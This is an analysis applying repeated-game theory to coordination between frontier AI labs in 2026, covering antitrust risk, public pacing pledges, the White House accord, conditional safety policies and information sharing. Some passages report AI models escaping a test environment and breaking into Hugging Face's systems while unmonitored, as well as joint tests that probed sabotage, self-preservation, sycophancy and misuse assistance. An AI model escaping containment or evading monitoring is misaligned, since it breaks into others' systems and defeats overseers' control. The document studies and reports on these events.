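Tit for tat is usually lawful, because competitors may watch each other and respond as long as each makes its own decisions. Public offers to cooperate are riskier. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, over a call with investors in which the company described how it would end a price war if its rival did the same.

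The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published its own conditional statement before the events of that summer. According to Felstead, the institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Taken literally, this resembles suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. Two labs that both followed this policy would race forever unless they could arrange to stop at the same time, and making that arrangement creates the legal risk.

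### What an exemption would change

The smallest change would be official guidance. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Guidance and letters make the federal government less likely to bring a case, but customers and states can still sue.

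Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that if courts accepted safety as a justification for limiting competition, companies would soon cite many other social goals as justifications too.

Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect labs when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. Sharing information about threats could bring labs' estimates of the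 shared risk closer together, but an exemption for it wouldn't allow them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

A broad antitrust exemption would remove the expected cost of lawsuits, and it could let labs sign contracts with penalties that courts would enforce. It would not require any lab to join, and labs would still have to find out whether their rivals were complying.

Felstead notes that a law requiring labs to stop at specified levels of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. It would also bind labs that had refused to sign an agreement. He considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

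### The worry about incumbents

In the standard game, mutual restraint gives each lab 3 points a round instead of 1. The extra 2 points might come from a lower risk of disaster, or from charging customers more for older models while spending less on new ones. Repeated-game theory applies equally to both kinds of cooperation, and the restraint would look much the same to a regulator.

Many critics suspect the second motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic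 was winning the race when it proposed slowing down.

A slowdown protects incumbents if it slows every lab by the same proportion. Safety rules with high fixed costs also favor large companies over small ones. A ceiling on capability would instead let followers catch up, but it would still deprive customers of better models, so the labs would need to show that the reduction in risk justified this loss.

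All the results on cooperation assume self-interested players, so an agreement should not be rejected just because the labs are acting in their own interest. Their self-interest is, however, a reason to give others a say in what the agreement contains.

### From the July statement to the White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called on Washington to back international work on tools for controlling how fast automated AI development proceeds. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Labs are more likely to coordinate if each knows that people at the others see the same danger. But employees cannot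 commit their employers. Meta AI's chief scientist signed, and two months later Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
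3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to Huamani and Chan, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses was the most feasible, a shared system of testing before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m., and three other AI CEOs endorsed it within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. These statements made mutual restraint a more obvious outcome to aim for, but none of them included a speed, a date or a penalty, so they set no terms that a lab could break.

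Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Altman was right about the first step, which each lab can take by itself, but a joint limit on progress is the kind of agreement for which Amodei wanted protection.

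David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were only after regulatory capture or an advantage in the election. That doesn't follow, because a lab that would gladly join a general slowdown may still have good reason not to go first, as in a stag hunt. But a lab that took up his challenge and slowed down alone, at a disadvantage to itself, would give evidence that its statements weren't just cheap talk.

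On September 18, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune, they argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of September 12, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* also describes the alleged offense as publicly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

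The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct by competitors is not enough by itself. The companies' statements praise a proposal whose details they had not settled. That made the endorsements useless as a commitment, but it also gives the labs a good defense in court. Adding the missing details would strengthen the case against them. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

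The companies also asked for more protection than the waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the idea as an attempt to keep out competitors. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had already said in April that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to collaborate unlawfully. The Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in mid-November whether an exemption was needed, and none was publicly known to have passed by early December.

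On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems;
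- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but it allows for these measures to become law eventually. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

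The accord addresses how carefully companies develop their models, but none of its four layers limits how fast they may do so. It also does little to help rivals monitor each other, because each company's auditors report to its own board. The president's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust liability if their meetings go beyond safety standards. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that encouragement from government officials could not excuse an agreement that Congress had not authorized.

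Karpf's objection to Amodei's plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) also applies here. He argues that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, an evaluator can expose a hidden breach, but the consequences depend on customers, employees and rival labs.

### The hotline and Amodei's second essay

In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, the kind of error that sets off needless retaliation between players who reciprocate. But a government can hide an incident by not reporting it, and reporting does not slow development.

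Amodei's second essay, which appeared on November 30, relied less on agreement between companies and more on legislation. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development as a whole. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem if Congress passed it. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes.

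Amodei also described what he calls the race to the top, a way to reward restraint without an agreement. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. In the standard game, this lowers the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff fell from 5 points to 4, the minimum δ for grim trigger would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Mowshowitz agrees that the recruiting effect is useful, but objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by staying at the front. He also considers its safety standards woefully inadequate.

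The essay also announced that Anthropic had taken a costly step alone, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. These steps involve no agreement with a competitor, so they carry little antitrust risk.

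The public commitments of 2026 differ in what they cover, but none of them carries a legal penalty for moving too fast.

| Step | Whom it binds | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Nobody, since it is a request | Nobody, since it contains no promise | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own choice | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
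| Endorsements of September 12 | Nobody | Nobody, since they set no limit | Charges of hypocrisy |
| White House accord | The six companies, morally | Their auditors and boards | Internal correction, and bad publicity if it became known |
| US–China hotline | Neither government to any limit on development | The other government, through its own intelligence | No announced penalty |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own choice | The evaluators, and rivals only later | Bad publicity |

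### Whether any lab slowed down

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that paused without an incident forcing it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to a Fortune headline from September 26, OpenAI was also pausing training, for a second time, after its agents had escaped a secure test environment. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because a lab has its own reasons to stop and repair a security failure, whatever its rivals are doing.

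Neither interruption has produced a measurable slowdown in released models. Anthropic set a new record on Epoch AI's index eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI roughly matched it about a week later. The September statements had no quick effect, but they may still have been sincere, because labs begin work on their models well before they release them.

The delay will be hard to measure even in hindsight. The best score on Epoch's index used to rise by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks. At the faster rate between June and November, six weeks adds about 3.5 points. The gap between one record and the next has been larger than that. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models while it waits, which could make up for part of the lost time.

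Delaying first is a better signal than another endorsement, since a lab that only wanted its rivals to slow down would prefer not to slow down itself. The signal is still ambiguous, because better security also benefits Anthropic directly. As of early December, no other lab was publicly known to have matched the delay. The evaluators inside Anthropic should be able to confirm when pretraining begins, but rival labs will have to rely on what the evaluators tell them.

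## Which kinds of cooperation between labs meet the conditions

Labs already share information about attacks on their models, but no two labs are publicly known to have agreed on how fast to develop new models. Each kind of cooperation is a separate game, and the games differ in how tempting it is to cheat, how soon a rival can respond, and which companies have to take part. The conditions for reciprocity can therefore hold for one kind of cooperation and fail for another.

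### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI companies fund to work on safety and security. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI is the only one of the five American frontier labs not on that list.

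Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what the members signed in March 2025. They may voluntarily tell each other about three things:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at developing biological weapons.

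According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a post citing Bloomberg, reports that in April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models.

Suppose that sharing a report costs a lab c, and that receiving one is worth b. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the formulas for grim trigger and tit for tat both give

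δ ≥ c/b.

If sharing costs a tenth of what receiving is worth, a δ of only 0.1 is enough.

The low cost matters because cheating is hard to detect. A lab that finds a jailbreak and keeps quiet looks the same as a lab that found nothing. If the others take k rounds to notice, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ c/b. At δ = 0.9, this exchange would survive if cheating stayed hidden for up to 21 rounds, while the standard prisoner's dilemma allows only 6.

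Retaliation is also easier to target. Members could stop sending reports to a company that never contributes while continuing to help each other, whereas a lab that retaliates by racing again does so against every other lab.

Labs have more to lose by sharing news of dangerous capabilities than by sharing jailbreaks, because a lab that reports what its unreleased model can do also reveals how advanced it is. Legal uncertainty makes sharing riskier still. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called in May for clearer protections, and Meserole asked for guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share.

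Members may also disagree about which discoveries are worth reporting. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale the Forum proposed in November. The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use, much as security specialists grade software flaws.

### Testing each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI simultaneously published the results of tests on each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the tests used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). No model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to assist with misuse and sometimes gave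 detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's models were more cautious but sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

Because the two companies published at the same time, neither could read the other's verdict before deciding how harsh to be. Each could also check the other's findings against its own model, which limits exaggeration. It would be harder to catch a tester who deliberately overlooked a flaw than one who exaggerated.

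For the tests, each lab gave the other special access with relaxed safeguards. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked this access shortly afterward in a dispute over terms of use. A lab can thus end this kind of cooperation immediately, and with one rival only. That makes retaliation easy, but an unrelated commercial dispute can also end the testing.

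A single round of labs testing each other's models does not establish reciprocity, but labs release major models often enough to repeat the tests several times a year. Two labs can benefit without waiting for others to join. Testing unreleased models would reveal more about the risks, but it would also show a competitor what a lab plans to release.

An independent tester could avoid part of that problem. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned their own standards body and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says they modeled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies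 had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. They have not announced what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy stating which safeguards it would have in place before its models reached given levels of danger, and promised to pause if they were not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

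A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do resembles the strategy of always cooperating, which a rival can exploit in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has contained such a clause since April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

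Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

Anthropic dropped its original pledge in February 2026. One executive's explanation, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three conditional promises appear in an appendix:

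- If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

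"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed was close to that doubling, so the first two promises may soon matter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized Anthropic for abandoning commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the original pledge was meant to hold regardless of what rivals did.

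### Whether the clauses deter anyone

Tit for tat deters defection because the rival expects retaliation and expects it to hurt. OpenAI's clause is weak on both counts. Suppose a rival saves 1 point a round by weakening its safeguards, takes 3 points' worth of business from OpenAI, and bears 2 points of added risk. The rival gains 2 points overall, so OpenAI's response would deter it only if OpenAI won back more than two-thirds of the lost business.

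The clause mainly permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards toward a rival's standard. This might not remove the rival's advantage, since OpenAI has to stay more careful than the rival. OpenAI also can't threaten to make the world more dangerous, because it may lower its safeguards only if this adds no meaningful risk. A rival can't count on a response either, because OpenAI says only that it "could" respond, after an investigation of unknown length. Nor does OpenAI promise to restore its safeguards if the rival restores its own, as tit for tat would require.

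The rule's limits still have some value, because if two labs both followed it, neither would be the first to weaken its safeguards. With more labs, though, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab.

Mistakes could have the same effect. Suppose two labs each underestimate the other's safeguards by about 10 percent, and take turns setting their own just above the level they think the other has. If each move brings a lab to 91 percent of its rival's true level, six moves leave the safeguards at 57 percent of where they began, although neither lab wanted to be less careful than the other. OpenAI's duties to confirm the facts and share evidence that it is still the more careful lab would help prevent this.

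Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is closer to real reciprocity. A rival that maintains strong safeguards can gain a delay from Anthropic when Anthropic's own precautions fall short, but Anthropic is released from the promise if the rival drops its safeguards.

But a single careless competitor, or a lack of evidence about one, is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If Anthropic had an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each of four careful rivals, independently, it would have only a 41 percent chance of getting it about all four. Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases. It also says it would strongly consider pausing even when none of the three promises applies. That is reassuring, but it makes it harder for a rival to know what it would gain by being careful.

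Anthropic's promise about a clear lead does not depend on other labs doing the same. It resembles the behavior of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, who slows down while a rival catches up. Because the best released models are nearly level, Anthropic would rarely have to act on the promise.

All these promises are also easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a new version can take effect the day it appears. Rivals see the new wording immediately but may get no advance warning.

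### Holding back a finished model

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public. Anthropic instead gave trusted security specialists access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. According to Meserole's testimony, the model caused concern because it was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking ability.

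The head start was short. Anthropic published its technical report on Mythos on April 7, and by April 30 the UK AI Security Institute had reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could break through a complex simulated network. Withholding a model gives defenders time, but rivals soon develop the same capability.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold and described the stronger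 safeguards it required for release.

A rival could have read this episode as either compliance with OpenAI's framework or a breach of it. The framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new security requirements and let other training and testing of Astra continue. It could reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and was specifying the safeguards as it went, but a competitor inclined to distrust OpenAI could still have called the partial pause a breach.

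Neither company made its restraint depend on what a rival did. The two cases are evidence that labs will hold back alone for a while when their own model looks dangerous enough, but not that reciprocity works.

### Slowing training and automated research

OpenAI also slowed training that summer. During tests of hacking ability, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

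Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. A lab could therefore save a substantial amount of computing power by skipping the monitoring, and its rivals could not easily tell.

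Neither OpenAI's pause nor Anthropic's later delay in pretraining was part of an exchange with a competitor, though the labs did discuss such an exchange. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that in June, Anthropic wanted labs to be able to verify that rivals had stopped, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret". OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace. It later supported combining collective action by labs with government measures, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

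The AI Futures Project has suggested rules that auditors might be able to check. One would bar labs from using an AI for research until at least nine months after it finished training; Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days. Another would require labs to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, because a lab gains little from making discoveries that its rivals can read. Under either rule, auditors would still need extensive access to every participating lab.

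### The five kinds compared

| Kind of cooperation | Repeated often? | Breach seen quickly? | Easily misread? | Could one breach decide the race? | Who must take part? | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Yes, as threats appear | No | Yes, since silence is ambiguous | No | Any two labs | Yes, because cheating gains so little |
| Testing each other's models | It could be, several times a year | A refusal at once, a biased test slowly | Sometimes | No | Any two labs | Yes, for released models |
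| Published safety policies | Yes, with each model | New wording at once, poor practice slowly | Yes | Not usually | All labs with similarly dangerous models | Close call |
| Holding back a finished model | Every few months | Yes, on release | Sometimes | Unlikely | Labs with similar models | Close call |
| Slowing training or automated research | Rarely | No | Yes | Possibly | Every lab that could overtake | Not without outside verification |

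Safety policies are a borderline case because rivals can respond to some violations much sooner than others. If a lab openly weakens its policy, rivals might respond within three months, which is soon enough for tit for tat under the earlier assumptions about how long the game will last. If the lab keeps the wording but neglects the safeguards, rivals might need 18 months to find out and respond, which is too slow even for grim trigger. Outside auditors therefore matter more to these policies than the wording does.

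When the reply to a withheld model comes within six months, δ is 0.74, which is only just high enough for tit for tat. It would be too low if the temptation payoff rose from 5 to about 5.3.

The margin is much wider if both labs have a finished model ready to release. Each could then respond to a rival's release within a month, which gives a δ of 0.95. Restraint is more fragile when only one lab has such a model, because its rival can't respond with a release of its own. In either case, holding back a release protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing research.

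### Whether small exchanges lead to larger ones

One objection is that labs cooperate on jailbreaks because so little is at stake. A company that intends to win the race by any means has no reason to withhold a jailbreak report, and it may benefit from a reputation for being helpful. The Forum's members have raced each other throughout its existence.

Supporters reply that small exchanges help make larger ones possible. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating institutions from scratch. In 1999, Joel Watson gave this view some support from economic theory by showing how two partners who doubt each other's intentions can begin with low stakes and raise them gradually.

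A trial is more informative when more of the untrustworthy rivals would fail it. Suppose that a lab thinks each rival is 40 percent likely to reciprocate in a slowdown. In a group of five with δ = 0.9, it needs that figure to be at least 54 percent to cooperate. If three-quarters of untrustworthy rivals would cheat in the trial, a rival that passes is 73 percent likely to be trustworthy, which is enough. If they would all behave well until the stakes rose, the figure stays at 40 percent. Passing raises it to 54 percent or more only if at least 43 percent of untrustworthy rivals would fail the trial.

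Sharing jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of a lab's character. Delaying a profitable release, or letting in outside evaluators who may report unwelcome findings, is better evidence because the lab gives up more by doing it.

Labs could also link the two kinds of cooperation, so that a lab that broke a slowdown would be excluded from the exchange of threat information. At δ = 0.4, where a lab gains 0.67 points by breaking the standard agreement, this would work if receiving the information were worth at least 1.33 points a round and sharing it reduced a lab's payoff by a tenth of that. The 1.33 points are two-thirds of what the slowdown itself is worth to each lab, which seems more than jailbreak reports are worth. Linking the two would also let a false accusation about training end a working exchange as well as the slowdown.

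The means of checking may carry over better than trust, because secure channels, legal protocols, shared severity scales and trained auditors remain useful whatever the labs think of each other. The AI Futures Project would apply the same gradual approach to a slowdown. Labs would first have to spend about 5 percent of their computing power on published safety research, a share low enough to do little harm if they spent all of it on capabilities instead. The requirement would rise to 25 percent once the system worked.

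The difficulty with building up to a slowdown in steps is the time it takes. The Forum began in July 2023, and its members took 20 months to sign an agreement on sharing threat information, the easiest of the five kinds of cooperation. If each harder step took as long, labs would still be several years away from a slowdown.
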